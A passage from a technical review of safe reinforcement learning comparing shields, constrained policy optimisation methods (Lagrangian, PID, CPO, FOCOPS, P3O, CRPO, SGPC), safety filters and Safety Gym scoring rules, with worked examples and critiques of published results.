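In the row of cells, the search might first find that moving down is safe for an agent in cell 2 or 3. It could then add cell 1, because moving right from there leads to a situation already in the region.

Once the region is ready, the shield follows a short routine at every step:

1. For each available action, work out every belief support that might result, one for each possible observation.
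2. Permit the action only if all of these are in the winning region.
3. Let the agent choose among the permitted actions, then update the belief support from what it observes.

A shield differs in this respect from the safety filters common in continuous control, which replace an unsafe action after the agent proposes it.

The search took 6 seconds for Refuel and 2 for Obstacle on a laptop. In Refuel, only about 0.02% of the belief supports were safe. Because the solver looks for simple policies, it can miss a safe belief support. The shield may then block a harmless action, but it never allows an unsafe one. Junges and colleagues report that the regions they found were the largest possible, but the exact method used for comparison finished on only 3 of 12 test cases.

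A shield cannot make the agent move toward the goal. If the agent always has a nonzero chance of choosing each permitted action, it will reach the goal with probability one, but this could take arbitrarily long.

### What the designer must know

Like the method for consumption MDPs, the calculation needs the possible transitions but not their probabilities. It also needs the possible starting states and the observations each state can produce.

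A shield can permit unsafe moves if its model omits a transition. For example, if the designer of the row of cells assumed that every move covered exactly one cell, the shield would permit moving right from cell 2, and a slip would put the agent in the trap.

Extra transitions in the list do less harm than missing ones. Carr and colleagues show that if the list includes transitions that cannot happen, the agent still never enters a bad state, although the shield may be too cautious. The guarantee that the agent reaches its goal requires an exact list, because the shield could otherwise leave the agent in a place where the only way forward is a listed transition that cannot happen.

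### Results on six tasks

Carr and colleagues tested five learning algorithms: DQN, DDQN, PPO, a version of SAC with memory, and REINFORCE, a simple method that adjusts the policy after whole episodes. The table gives the size of each task and how long its shield took to compute.

| Task | What the agent must do | States | Shield time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | find the exit among traps | 37 | 2 s |
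| Refuel | cross the grid without crashing or running out of charge | 270 | 6 s |
| Rocks | test rocks, collect a valuable one and deliver it | 331 | 19 s |
| Evade | reach a door before a faster robot catches it | 4,232 | 142 s |
| Intercept | meet a robot before it leaves the grid | 4,705 | 116 s |
| Avoid | cross the grid past patrolling robots | 5,976 | 167 s |

REINFORCE trained for 5,000 episodes on each task, and its violations were counted. In the third setting below, the shield was active at first, then intervened less and less often until it was off.

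| Setting | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield | 0 | 0 |
| Shield phased out | 27 | 5 |

These numbers are averages over the six tasks, but the caption of the original table is unclear about what they count. An episode can contain at most one violation, so probably 3,153 of the 5,000 training episodes, or 63%, included one. It is also unclear whether the count after training covers 5,000 episodes. If it does, the rate fell to about 20%.

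The theory guarantees zero violations with the shield on, provided that the software works and the model is right. The 27 violations with the shield off are more informative, because no theorem guarantees a low number in that case. They suggest that the agent learned most of the safe behaviour while training with the shield. On Obstacle, removing the shield gradually kept returns higher than switching it off all at once.

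The unshielded total partly reflects the rewards. In Refuel, an agent earns nothing whether it crashes or wanders until the episode ends, so one that is unlikely to arrive has no reason to prefer wandering to crashing.

In Obstacle, the rewards discourage risk. Ending in a trap instead of at the exit lowers the return by 2,000, so even a 1% chance of being trapped is as bad as 20 extra moves. The agent still took such risks because it estimated them badly. In one example, a DQN agent could have been in any of several cells, and moving south had the highest estimated value, 784. From some of those cells, moving south led towards a trap, and the agent fell into it two moves later. When the possible cells were all in the dangerous column, the same network's estimate for moving south was −456. The agent had apparently learned that the move was bad there but gave this too little weight when it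 was unsure of its position.

Shields also helped agents learn faster on several tasks. Without a shield, an agent moving at random in Obstacle crashed after about 12 steps on average. With a shield, it reached the exit after about 47 steps, so it had successful runs to learn from at the start.

On Evade, the shield made little difference to the return. A random agent reached the door in about 1% of episodes without a shield and 8% with one, and the shield improved trained REINFORCE agents only marginally. The shield often blocked nothing. When it did block a move, the agent usually had another that was just as good, such as going east instead of south or stopping to scan the grid. The collisions it prevented were also very unlikely even without a shield, so preventing them barely affected the average return, though it might matter a great deal for a real robot.

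When Carr and colleagues used very short episodes in Refuel, the shield could lower the return. The unshielded rover often reached the goal in under 13 steps by risking an empty battery, while the shielded rover turned back to recharge and ran out of time. Longer episodes gave the shielded rover several attempts, and its disadvantage disappeared. Which agent earns the higher return on Refuel can therefore depend on the episode length, even with the same grid and battery.

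### Shields for larger grids

A single shield for the whole task soon becomes too slow to compute. In *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*, Sheng, Parker and Feng (2023) build what they call a factored shield by dividing the grid into parts and computing a winning region for each. They start with the part that contains the goal. The safe entrances to that part then serve as goals for its neighbours, and so on across the grid.

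Factoring the shield can make it more cautious. In one example, a robot just inside a room has obstacles ahead and below, and its only safe route is to step back into the previous room and enter again. The single shield permits this, but the factored one does not, because the cells in the previous room do not guarantee a safe return.

Sheng and colleagues tested planning instead of learning. Their agent uses POMCP to simulate many possible futures before each move. They tried two kinds of shield, one that checks only the next move and one that also checks every move inside the simulations. The agent received a reward of 1,000 for reaching the target, a penalty of 1 for moving or standing idle, and a penalty of 3 for recharging. The table shows the average return over 10 runs, with visits to unsafe states in brackets.

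| Refuel version | No shield | Single shield, next move | Single shield, all moves | Factored shield, next move | Factored shield, all moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6, battery 8 | 861 (20.4) | 796 (0) | 940 (0) | 913 (0) | 918 (0) |
| 9 × 9, battery 6 | 742 (40.0) | −262 (0) | 905 (0) | −260 (0) | 761 (0) |
| 12 × 12, battery 8 | −199 (192.1) | timed out | timed out | −248 (0) | 934 (0) |

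On the largest grid (1,081 states), the single shield was still not ready after an hour. The factored shield was ready by then, but it was useful only when it also checked the planner's simulated moves. Otherwise the planner kept choosing moves to set up later ones that the shield would forbid. A return of −248 with no violations probably means that the rover moved around and recharged but never reached its destination.

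Given its return of −199, the unshielded rover probably ran down its battery after seven or eight moves and then stood still, adding a violation at every step, so the figure of 192.1 violations does not mean 192 separate accidents.

These guarantees are also slightly weaker than those for Carr and colleagues' learners, because POMCP represents the belief support by a sample of possible states (initially 10,000 here), which can miss an unlikely state. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge this risk for the version that checks only the next move.

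Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu applied a similar idea to learning agents. They divided Refuel and Obstacle into quadrants and computed a separate shield for each. The agent may take only the actions that all of these shields permit. The time limit was 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

| Task | States in whole task | Time for single shield | States per part | Time for compositional shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
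| Refuel, 6 × 6, battery 8 | 270 | 6 s | 101 | 6 s |
| Refuel, 10 × 10, battery 12 | 1,201 | 816 s | 651 | 150 s |
| Refuel, 16 × 16, battery 18 | 4,609 | timed out | 1,235 | 860 s |
| Obstacle, 16 × 16 | 257 | 6,314 s | 101 | 1,504 s |
| Obstacle, 20 × 20 | 401 | timed out | 145 | 1,605 s |
| Intercept, 16 × 16 | 49,235 | timed out | 10,032 | 4,601 s |

The gain is large, but these numbers don't clearly support the paper's claim of "two orders of magnitude". The biggest task that a single shield could handle was a version of Evade with 10,368 states, and 49,235 is less than five times that. For Refuel, the factor is under four. Evade on a 16 × 16 grid was probably larger than any of these, but the size of its full model is unknown because building it timed out. The claim may be true of belief supports, which the paper does not count.

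Agents with compositional shields had no violations. They succeeded in 75% of runs during training, compared with 90% for a single shield, and both reached 95% afterwards. The unshielded agent reached 40%. Its violation counts are again 3,153 and 1,023, even though this paper uses four tasks instead of six, so they do not appear to be new measurements.

The safety theorem for these shields proves that no action permitted by all of them leads to a bad state, but not that such an action always exists. For example, if cells 1 and 2 in the row belonged to different parts, an agent unsure which of the two it was in would have one shield that permitted only moving right and another that permitted only moving down.

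The choice of parts matters for the same reason. The 2025 paper suggests that designers could track fuel separately from avoiding collisions. Suppose the rover has 5 units left and the station is 4 cells away, with an obstacle on the direct path. A fuel shield without a map of obstacles would send the rover straight up to the obstacle, where the collision shield would stop it from continuing and the fuel shield would stop it from going around. The quadrants used in the experiments avoid this problem by keeping position and charge together.

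### The objection about unequal knowledge

A shielded agent has a complete list of what can happen in its task, while an ordinary learner has to discover the dangers by encountering them. One could object that comparing 3,153 violations with none measures the value of this list and is weak evidence about the learning methods.

Carr and colleagues partly tested the point on Obstacle by giving an unshielded learner two extra inputs, the belief support and the list of actions the shield would have permitted. It still did much worse than a shielded learner with only the ordinary observations, so having the information was not enough, and enforcing it made a real difference. But the unshielded learner could ignore the list and had to learn what it meant by crashing, and a designer who had such a list would be unlikely to use it that way.

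Sheng and colleagues' unshielded planner is a stronger baseline in one respect, because its simulator reflects the true transition probabilities as well as which transitions are possible. It still entered unsafe states on every task, but its rewards did little to discourage this. In their version of Obstacle, a collision carried a penalty of 5, while reaching the target earned 1,000. Standing idle with an empty battery carried a smaller penalty per step than recharging. A planner that accepts an occasional collision may be acting optimally under those rewards.

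The objection is therefore right that the comparison is unfair. A fairer test would give a planner or a constrained learner the same list of transitions and penalize it heavily for violations, but none of these experiments does so. The objection is weaker as an argument against using shields. If Satija and colleagues are right that complete safety requires prior knowledge of the dangers, anyone who needs zero violations during training has to supply that knowledge in some form.

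Carr and colleagues build a shield from a list of the transitions that are possible in a task. They argue that engineers often know these transitions even when they can only guess at the probabilities. This is plausible for a battery, since a manufacturer can usually state the most energy that a move will use, but less plausible for unmapped obstacles. In Refuel, one shield works for all of training because the obstacle and the stations do not move, whereas Safety Gym rearranges its obstacles every episode. Carr and colleagues also warn that a shield built from a wrong list may let the agent violate the requirement. They computed their shields from the same models that generated the tasks, so their experiments do not measure how often this happens.

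## How constrained learning methods handle a cost limit

A shield needs a list of every transition that can happen. Most methods compared on Safety Gym and similar suites have no such list, so they have to learn from the costs they incur how to stay within the limit. The Lyapunov method gives each state a cost allowance, and Sauté RL adds the remaining allowance to the state. The more common methods change the rule that updates the policy instead of changing the task.

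Most constrained learning methods train two extra networks, called critics, alongside the policy, one to estimate future return and the other to estimate future cost. J_r is the current policy's average return per episode, and J_c is its average cost per episode.

### Lagrangian methods

Ray and colleagues state the constrained problem as a contest between the policy and the Lagrange multiplier λ:

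max over policies, min over λ ≥ 0, of J_r − λ(J_c − d).

A Lagrangian method alternates between two steps:

1. Change the policy slightly in the direction that raises J_r − λJ_c.
2. Measure J_c and set λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d)), where η is a small step size.

Suppose the cost is 60, the limit is 25 and η is 0.01. Then λ rises by 0.01 × 35 = 0.35. If the next policy has a cost of 50, λ rises by another 0.25. λ keeps rising until the cost falls to the limit. At that point λ is at its peak, so the cost continues to fall below the limit.

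In the two-route task, the short route saves 4 moves but crosses 2 obstacles. The right multiplier λ is 2, and the best probability p of taking the short route is 1/2. Raising p changes J_r − λJ_c at a rate of 4 − 2λ, so the agent learns to take the short route more often when λ is below 2 and less often when λ is above 2.

Suppose an agent takes a short route through obstacles with probability p, and λ is the penalty for each obstacle it crosses. Starting from p = 1 and λ = 0, each round adds 0.1 × (4 − 2λ) to p, keeping p between 0 and 1, and then adds 0.5 × (2p − 1) to λ. After four rounds λ is 2, but it continues to rise because the agent is still crossing too many obstacles. In round 8, p falls to about 1/2 and λ is about 3.1. By round 11 the agent has stopped using the short route. The penalty then drops below 2, and p is back at 1 by round 18.

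These swings never fade. Since λ returns to the same value after each cycle, the cost over a cycle averages exactly the limit, but the policy that remains when training stops could come from any point in the cycle. The example is extreme because reward and cost both change in proportion to p. In most tasks, each further gain in reward adds more cost than the last, which damps the swings.

The slow build-up of λ is also the method's main strength. If the cost stays above the limit for any reason, including critic errors, λ keeps rising until the policy responds. The method needs only a measurement of the average cost and works with almost any learning algorithm.

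Tight limits cause a different problem, which is that λ recovers slowly after a bad round. Cost cannot fall below zero, so λ can fall by at most ηd per round, but a single bad round can raise it by much more. An agent that ignores cost incurs roughly 160 per round at level 2 of Goal. With η = 0.01, undoing the rise in λ from one such round takes 6 rounds with no cost if d = 25, and 31 if d = 5. With a limit of zero, λ can never fall. This may partly explain why PPOLag agents stopped attempting most tasks in HASARD's hard mode.

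Constrained methods can handle more moderate limits. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained PPOLag with limits of 15, 25 and 35 in *CRAX*, a suite that simulates thousands of robots in parallel on a graphics processor. PPOLag adapted to all three, but tightening the limit from 25 to 15 reduced reward much more than loosening it to 35 increased it.

### What PID control adds

In 2020 Adam Stooke and colleagues proposed setting λ with a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a standard tool in engineering. With e = J_c − d as the current excess, the rule is

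λ = max(0, K_P e + K_I I + K_D D),

where I is the running sum of past excesses, kept at zero or above, and D is the rise in J_c since the last measurement, or zero if J_c fell. The designer chooses the three constants K. With only the integral term, the rule is essentially the ordinary multiplier.

The proportional term responds to the excess at this moment. It shrinks as the cost approaches the limit and turns negative below it, so λ starts to come down before the cost has fallen too far. Adding a proportional term with K_P = 1 to the two-route example nearly removes the oscillation:

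| Round | p with the ordinary multiplier | p with a proportional term |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 11 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| 15 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 18 | 1.00 | 0.51 |

The derivative term responds to changes in the cost. If the cost has risen from 10 to 20 and the limit is 25, the cost is still below the limit, so the proportional term lowers λ. The derivative term raises λ by 10 K_D, which can restrain the agent before the cost reaches the limit.

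The derivative term makes the method more sensitive to noise. Obstacle layouts change every episode, so the cost varies a lot even under a fixed policy. On the easier Goal task with the Point robot, the cost for agents trained by several methods had a standard deviation of about 24 across test episodes. Ray and colleagues measured cost over batches of 30 episodes, which would leave a standard error of about 4. Two batches from the same policy would then typically differ by about 6, and the derivative term would respond to any such rise as if it were a trend. Averaging over more batches reduces the noise but delays the response.

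In the CRAX experiments, the PID version exceeded the cost limit less during training than PPOLag on every easiest-level task where either method exceeded it.

### Constrained policy optimisation

Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced constrained policy optimisation (CPO) in 2017. Each update solves a small constrained problem of its own, without carrying over a multiplier from the previous update.

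CPO builds on TRPO, a learning method that restricts each update to a trust region. This is the set of policies close enough to the current one for its data to remain a fair guide. Let Δ be the change in the policy's parameters, and let g and b be the gradients of return and cost, which give the effect of a small change in each parameter. CPO chooses Δ to

maximise g · Δ, subject to

J_c + b · Δ ≤ d and ½ ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ.

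The matrix H measures how strongly a change in the parameters alters the policy's choices, and δ sets the size of the trust region. The objective and the cost constraint are linear approximations, so the problem is quick to solve. CPO then checks the proposed step against its data and shortens the step if necessary.

Sometimes the cost is so far above the limit that no step inside the trust region can bring it back. CPO then takes a recovery step, which ignores reward and lowers the predicted cost as far as the trust region allows:

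Δ = −√(2δ / bᵀH⁻¹b) · H⁻¹b.

If the trust region in the two-route task let p change by 0.1 per update, CPO would bring p from 1 down to 1/2 in five updates and keep it there. It would not overshoot, because it has no accumulated multiplier that must first come back down.

CPO depends on accurate cost estimates. If the true cost is 1.2 crossings, which is over the limit, but a batch of episodes averages 0.9, which is under it, CPO raises p. Random errors like this may cancel out over time, but a persistent error does not, because CPO keeps no record of past violations.

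Suppose each update achieves only half the cost reduction that CPO predicts, and increasing the reward adds 10 units of unpredicted cost. If the cost exceeds the limit by x before an update, it exceeds it by x/2 + 10 afterwards, so the excess settles at 20. With a limit of 25, the cost would stay at 45 even though CPO calculates every update to bring it down to 25. A Lagrange multiplier would keep rising until the excess disappeared.

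This may explain why CPO failed to fully meet the cost limit on nearly all of Ray and colleagues' tasks, while Lagrangian methods met it fairly reliably. The result surprised them, and the original CPO paper had found the opposite. They attribute CPO's failure to approximation errors and infer that Safety Gym is harder than the tasks in the original paper. They also left out part of the original method, a learned predictor of failures that reshaped the cost.

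CPO has a theoretical guarantee, but it is weak at the usual settings. After an update, the discounted cost is at most

d + √(2δ) · γε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest average change in expected cost, over all states, from letting the new policy choose one action before returning to the old policy. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the second term is about 1,400ε. If no step costs more than 1, the discounted cost cannot exceed 100 anyway, so the bound is uninformative once ε is above about 0.07.

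### FOCOPS, P3O and CRPO

Working with H takes a lot of computation for large networks. FOCOPS (first-order constrained optimisation in policy space) avoids it by computing an ideal target policy and then training the network to match it. The target multiplies the current probability of each action by exp((A_r − νA_c)/τ) and rescales the results to sum to 1. A_r is the extra return that the action brings compared with the policy's average, A_c is the extra cost, and τ controls how far the target can move from the current policy. If a fast action with A_r = A_c = 1 and a slow one with A_r = A_c = −1 are currently equally likely, then with ν = 2 and τ = 1 the target takes the fast action only 12% of the time. The multiplier ν still rises and falls with the measured excess, but the designer caps it, so FOCOPS cannot enforce a limit that needs a ν above the cap.

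P3O (penalised proximal policy optimisation) penalises only the excess over the limit, by maximising an approximation of J_r − κ max(0, J_c − d). In the two-route task, any κ above 2 makes p = 1/2 the only best choice, which no fixed penalty on every crossing can do. The designer therefore needs a large enough κ, but not an exact value. In the version that Tomilin and colleagues describe, κ grows while the agent is violating the limit, so the agent can incur a lot of cost before κ is large enough. Once it is, the penalty switches on and off abruptly as the measured cost crosses the limit. In CRAX, P3O learned quickly, but it exceeded the limit more during training than PPOLag, the PID version or FOCOPS on nearly every task at the easiest level where violations occurred.

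If the measured cost is within the limit, CRPO (constraint-rectified policy optimisation) takes a step that improves reward and ignores cost. Otherwise, it takes a step that reduces cost and ignores reward, so it needs no weight on cost. With steps of 0.1 in the two-route task, p would alternate between 0.5 and 0.6, and half the policies would exceed the limit unless the designer set a lower target. If the measured cost had a standard error of 4, a policy with a true cost of 27 would pass a check against a limit of 25 about 30% of the time. In an obstacle task, a step that only reduces cost may teach the robot to stand still, undoing some of what it has learned about reaching the goal.

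### Safety filters

All the methods above limit the average cost, so the agent still hits some obstacles. A safety filter instead checks each action before the agent carries it out and replaces any that could lead to failure.

The filter has to keep the robot inside the safe set, which contains every state from which some sequence of actions can avoid failure forever. Checking only for an immediate collision would miss some unsafe states. For example, a robot that moves at 1 metre per second and can slow down by 1 metre per second every second needs half a metre to stop. If it is 40 centimetres from a wall, no action can prevent a crash. The lowest safe fuel level in a consumption MDP marks the edge of the same kind of set.

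*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests two filters. Both rely on a fallback policy that the researchers trained only to avoid danger.

The value-based filter uses a network to estimate how safe the robot's situation is. If the estimate is too low, the fallback policy takes over for that step. The check is fast, but errors in the network can let the robot crash.

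The rollout-based filter uses a simulator:

1. Simulate the proposed action, followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy.
2. If the simulated robot comes to a stop without failing, carry out the proposed action.
3. Otherwise, carry out the fallback policy's action.

The robot can always stop safely, because the previous check found that the fallback policy can bring it to a safe stop. This holds only if the simulator matches the real robot and obstacles don't run into a robot that has stopped, so it would fail with Safety Gym's gremlins, which are moving obstacles.

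### The theorem on learning under a filter

Many researchers expect a filter to reduce the reward an agent can earn. Oh and colleagues prove that a perfect filter need not do so. A perfect filter always outputs an action that keeps the robot in the safe set, and never changes an action that is already safe. The theorem has three parts:

- The robot stays in the safe set throughout training, whatever the learning algorithm proposes.
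- An algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs with discounted, bounded rewards also converges when the filter is active.
- A policy within ε of the best return in the filtered task, when run through the same filter, is within ε of the best return that any policy can earn without ever risking failure.

The third part holds because a perfect filter outputs every safe action and no unsafe ones. Choosing the best action in the filtered task is therefore the same as choosing the best safe action in the original task, so the two tasks have the same optimal values.

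The theorem assumes that every episode starts in the safe set, that the dynamics and rewards do not change over time, and that a perfect filter exists. The learning algorithm's conditions, such as enough exploration, must also hold in the filtered task.

The third part of the theorem compares against policies that never fail. In the two-route task, a filter that treated any crossing as a failure would force the agent to take the long route in 10 moves, while an average limit of one crossing allows 8. The theorem therefore doesn't help someone who wants to use the full limit of 25. The result also depends on a permissive filter, because the best remaining policy may earn less if the filter blocks some safe actions.

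The policy still needs its filter after training. An unsafe proposal had the same consequences during training as the safe action that replaced it, so training did not discourage unsafe proposals. Carr and colleagues' agents remained mostly safe when their shield was phased out, but that shield removed unsafe actions before the agent chose.

### The filter experiment

Oh and colleagues used the Car robot from Safety-Gymnasium on two tasks. In their version of Goal, the robot had to reach a fixed goal without touching any of four pillars or crossing a surrounding wall. In Circle, it had to drive fast around a circle inside a square wall. The obstacles were in the same places in every episode, which makes the tasks easier than they are with the benchmark's usual random layouts.

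The filtered agents learned with SAC, a standard method that reuses past experience. The baselines were CPO and an unfiltered SAC agent whose episodes ended at the first violation. The main comparison used five random seeds and covered 100,000 training steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

Agents with the rollout-based filter committed no violations on either task. Those with the value-based filter committed some, but fewer than with either unfiltered method. On Goal, both filtered agents reached about the same return as unfiltered SAC. On Circle, the agent with the rollout-based filter learned faster and finished with a clearly higher return than the others. Oh and colleagues suggest that it did better because the filter removed unproductive crashes from its training data. The theorem doesn't predict this gain, since it concerns only the best return an agent can eventually reach.

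The count of zero violations begins only after the filter's fallback policy and safety network have been trained. They trained for 2 million steps, 20 times as long as the agent trained on Goal. An agent that learns about danger by trial and error presumably crashes often during such training. Those crashes are harmless in a simulator, but a robot that had to learn in the real world would need another source for its filter. The rollout-based filter also simulates up to 100 steps for every step the agent takes, or up to 10 million in all on Goal.

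The comparison with CPO is weak evidence. CPO learned much more slowly than the other methods and caught up with them on Goal when it trained for longer. The paper states that all the methods used networks of the same capacity, but its appendix lists layers of 64 units for CPO and 256 for SAC. Unfiltered SAC is the more useful baseline because it differs from the filtered agents mainly in having no filter.

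### Why old data makes cost estimates unreliable

PPOLag, CPO and most of the other constrained methods in these benchmarks are on-policy, meaning they learn only from episodes of the latest policy and then discard the data. Off-policy methods such as SAC and TD3 keep past steps in a replay buffer and learn from them repeatedly. They usually need fewer steps to learn a task, but reusing old data makes it harder to know whether the current policy meets the limit.

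An on-policy method can simply average the cost of its latest episodes. An off-policy method often relies on its cost critic, which it trains to match

c + γQ_c(s′, a′),

where c is a recorded cost, s′ is the next state in the record, and a′ is the action that the current policy would take there. Old policies may never have tried a′ in s′. In that case, the target depends on the critic's own guess, and nothing in the data corrects it. The policy then seeks out actions with a low estimated cost, which include those whose cost the critic has underestimated.

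The recorded states come from earlier policies, so an average over the buffer can include many hazards that the current policy no longer approaches, or omit new ones that it now approaches. If the multiplier depends on this average, a persistent error in the critic shifts the limit that the agent actually obeys.

In SafeOR-Gym, the off-policy methods rarely met the limit, which fits this account. But SACLag, Tomilin and colleagues' off-policy method, reused data and still met the limit of 25 on all four CRAX tasks on which they tried it. It adjusted λ using the cost of whole episodes, and its buffer kept only the latest million of 500 million steps. On two of the tasks its cost was only 5.4 and 0.4, while PPOLag used most of the allowed cost and earned more reward.

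### SGPC

*SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) identifies two causes of oscillation in off-policy Lagrangian methods. First, the multiplier λ falls once the policy is safe, so the pursuit of reward can push the policy out of the safe region again. Second, the critics learn mostly from behaviour outside the safe region and may misestimate rewards inside it.

SGPC stands for safety-guiding policy constraint. During each policy update, it looks for a slightly safer version of what the policy would do:

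1. Take a state from the replay buffer and the action a that the current policy chooses there.
2. Generate small random changes to a, 15 for running tasks and 63 for navigation, and include the option of no change.
3. Estimate the cost of each resulting action with the critic. Correct the estimates by subtracting the gap between the critic's average and the cost measured in recent episodes.
4. Pick the change Δ with the lowest value of 0.1 × |Δ| + max(0, corrected cost − d), where |Δ| is the total size of the change.
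5. If Δ is not zero, train the policy towards a + Δ with a weight μ.

For example, suppose the corrected cost of a is 30 and the limit is 25. Keeping a unchanged scores 5. A change of size 0.2 that lowers the cost to 27 scores 2.02, and a change of size 0.5 that lowers it to 24 scores 0.05. SGPC picks the change of size 0.5 because it has the lowest score.

The weight μ grows whenever step 4 finds a safer action, and it never falls. If the policy leaves the safe region again, μ applies at full strength immediately, whereas λ would have to build up again. The policy's objective weights this guided version and the ordinary Lagrangian one equally. Unlike a safety filter, SGPC affects only training, and the robot carries out whatever action its policy chooses.

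The correction in step 3 deals most directly with old data, but it uses a single number for all states. Liu and colleagues call it a heuristic because the two averages cover different states and different numbers of remaining steps. Their formulas apply the limit of 25 to a discounted cost, but their results are undiscounted totals. With γ = 0.99, a steady cost that adds up to 25 over 1,000 steps has a discounted total of about 2.5. The paper does not explain how its code converts one into the other.

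Liu and colleagues added SGPC to Lagrangian versions of SAC and TD3 and tested them on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In the first five, a simulated runner must stay below a speed limit, and the other three involve obstacles. Each entry below gives the average reward, with the average cost in brackets, over 500 test episodes from five trained agents.

| Task, limit 25 | SAC-Lagrangian | SAC with SGPC | TD3-Lagrangian | TD3 with SGPC |
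|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,331 (22.1) | 2,886 (7.0) | 2,540 (20.0) | 2,201 (5.0) |
| HalfCheetah | 3,322 (195.3) | 2,658 (0.0) | 2,186 (9.9) | 1,998 (15.6) |
| Hopper | 932 (17.1) | 1,121 (4.0) | 1,096 (72.9) | 827 (0.7) |
| Walker2d | 921 (27.1) | 2,831 (1.5) | 2,680 (14.1) | 2,851 (11.7) |
| Humanoid | 5,974 (0.5) | 6,006 (0.0) | 6,085 (28.6) | 5,926 (0.8) |
| Goal 1, Point | 20.6 (21.3) | 25.6 (12.6) | 23.5 (24.1) | 23.3 (9.6) |
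| Goal 1, Car | 34.8 (25.9) | 31.8 (13.0) | 29.9 (27.3) | 29.5 (14.4) |
| Button 1, Point | 32.6 (26.9) | 29.4 (14.4) | 34.7 (16.5) | 33.8 (8.8) |

Both SGPC versions met the limit on average on all eight tasks, compared with four for SAC-Lagrangian and five for TD3-Lagrangian. SGPC raised reward on five tasks with SAC but on only one with TD3. On the obstacle tasks, the SGPC agents used only about a third to three fifths of the permitted cost, so they were more cautious than the limit required, as one would expect with a weight that never falls.

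The difference was larger with tighter limits. With a limit of 5, both SGPC versions stayed within it on all four tasks Liu and colleagues tried. On Hopper, the Lagrangian and PID versions of SAC and TD3 all exceeded it, with costs from 33 to 390. At the usual limit of 25, removing the pull towards safer actions (step 5) from the TD3 version of SGPC raised its cost above the limit on all three tasks tested, which supports the claim that this step matters.

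The gain in reward on the Goal task with the Point robot is less certain. SAC-Lagrangian's average of 20.6 has a standard deviation of 10.3, which is consistent with four of the five agents earning about 26 and the fifth learning nothing. SAC with SGPC shows the same pattern in four of the five other settings that Liu and colleagues tried, with average rewards of 19 to 20. The advantage of SAC with SGPC at the default setting could therefore come from a single run.

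The number of random changes in step 2 also matters more than the paper suggests. On Hopper, SAC with SGPC had a cost of 4.0 when it used 16 candidates, the default for running tasks. When it used 64, the default for navigation, its cost was 41.9, well above the limit.

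## How runs are scored and ranked

Liu and colleagues judged SGPC by its average reward and average cost after training. Neither number includes the cost the robot incurred while learning. The scoring rules Ray and colleagues published with Safety Gym cover both periods.

### The Safety Gym protocol

The protocol records three numbers for each training run:

- The final return is the average sum of rewards per episode at the end of training.
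- The final episode cost is the average total cost per episode at the end of training. It should be no higher than the limit d.
- The cost rate is all cost incurred in training divided by the number of training steps.

Ray and colleagues' limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode corresponds to a cost rate of 0.025. Any run at or below that rate met the limit on average over all of training.

An agent whose final cost is over the limit ranks below every agent within it, so an agent with a return of 5 and a cost of 24 ranks above one with a return of 25 and a cost of 26. When two agents are within the limit and trained for the same length of time, one ranks higher if it has a higher return or a lower cost rate and is no worse on the other measure. If one has the higher return and the other has the lower cost rate, neither ranks higher.

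Ray and colleagues expected some disagreement about the cost rate. They preferred it to total cost because it allows comparisons between runs of different lengths. They counted all cost, not only the cost above the limit, because every unsafe step carries some risk. But they acknowledge that a run with widely varying costs can have the same rate as a steady one, and that a long run can offset high early costs. For example, if the first 1,000 episodes cost 150 each and all later ones cost 20, the cost rate after 10,000 episodes is 0.033, which is too high. After 30,000 episodes it is 0.024, which passes, although the total cost has more than doubled.

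### Scores relative to PPO

Returns and costs differ too much between tasks to average directly. Ray and colleagues therefore divide each agent's return and cost rate by those of PPO, which ignores cost, on the same task. For the final cost, they compare the excess over the limit with PPO's excess:

violation = max(0, J_c − d) / max(10⁻⁶, J_PPO − d),

where J_c is the agent's final episode cost and J_PPO is PPO's. If the agent's cost is 40, the limit is 25 and PPO's cost is 60, the violation is 15/35, or 0.43. A score of 0 means that the agent met the limit, and a score of 1 means that it was as far over as PPO.

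They then average these scores over tasks and random seeds. Each seed fixes the random numbers for a separate training run. A run that finishes 15 below the limit scores 0, so it does not offset one that finishes 15 above. For the same reason, chance variation always raises the score. If a method's final costs vary around 25 with a standard deviation of 4, its average excess is about 1.6, which gives a violation of 0.05 in the example. Ray and colleagues therefore accept an average violation that is "within noise of zero".

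Dividing by PPO's excess gives some tasks more weight than others. An excess of 15 scores 0.43 where PPO's cost is 60 but only 0.11 where it is 160, so going over the limit counts for less on crowded floors. The formula also fails on tasks where PPO meets the limit. In the CRAX suite, PPO's cost on the easiest Humanoid Height task is only 20.2, so a method with a cost of 26 would get a violation score of one million. Tomilin and colleagues instead report unscaled costs and count the tasks on which each method stays below 25.

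### Violations during training and after it

The final cost indicates whether the finished policy is safe enough to use, and the cost rate indicates how much harm the agent did while learning. Harm during training matters if the robot learns in the real world. Ray and colleagues expect real-world training to become more common because interactions with people are hard to simulate. Harm during training matters much less if the robot learns in a simulator. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) assumes simulated training and does not evaluate safety during training.

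A method can finish training within the cost limit but exceed it along the way. In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues measured training violations for PPOLag, PPOPID, P3O and FOCOPS. On the easiest Humanoid Velocity task, all four finished within the limit, but all except FOCOPS exceeded it during training. P3O finished with a cost of 19.3, but its excess over the limit averaged more than 25 per episode across training.

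Cumulative violation is the average amount by which an episode's cost exceeds the limit during training, divided by the limit. Episodes under the limit count as zero, so they don't offset high-cost episodes as they do in the cost rate. For example, suppose the limit is 25 per episode, the first 1,000 episodes of a run cost 100 each, and the next 9,000 cost 16 each. The average cost is 24.4 per episode (a cost rate of 0.0244), which meets the limit, but the cumulative violation is 0.3.

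*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) reports the opposite pattern. On the easier Goal task with the Point robot, its CPO agents had a cost rate of 0.01 during training, or about 10 per episode, but averaged 42.6 per episode in tests afterward. The test figure is imprecise because it comes from 10 episodes for each of three agents.

### What an average cost hides

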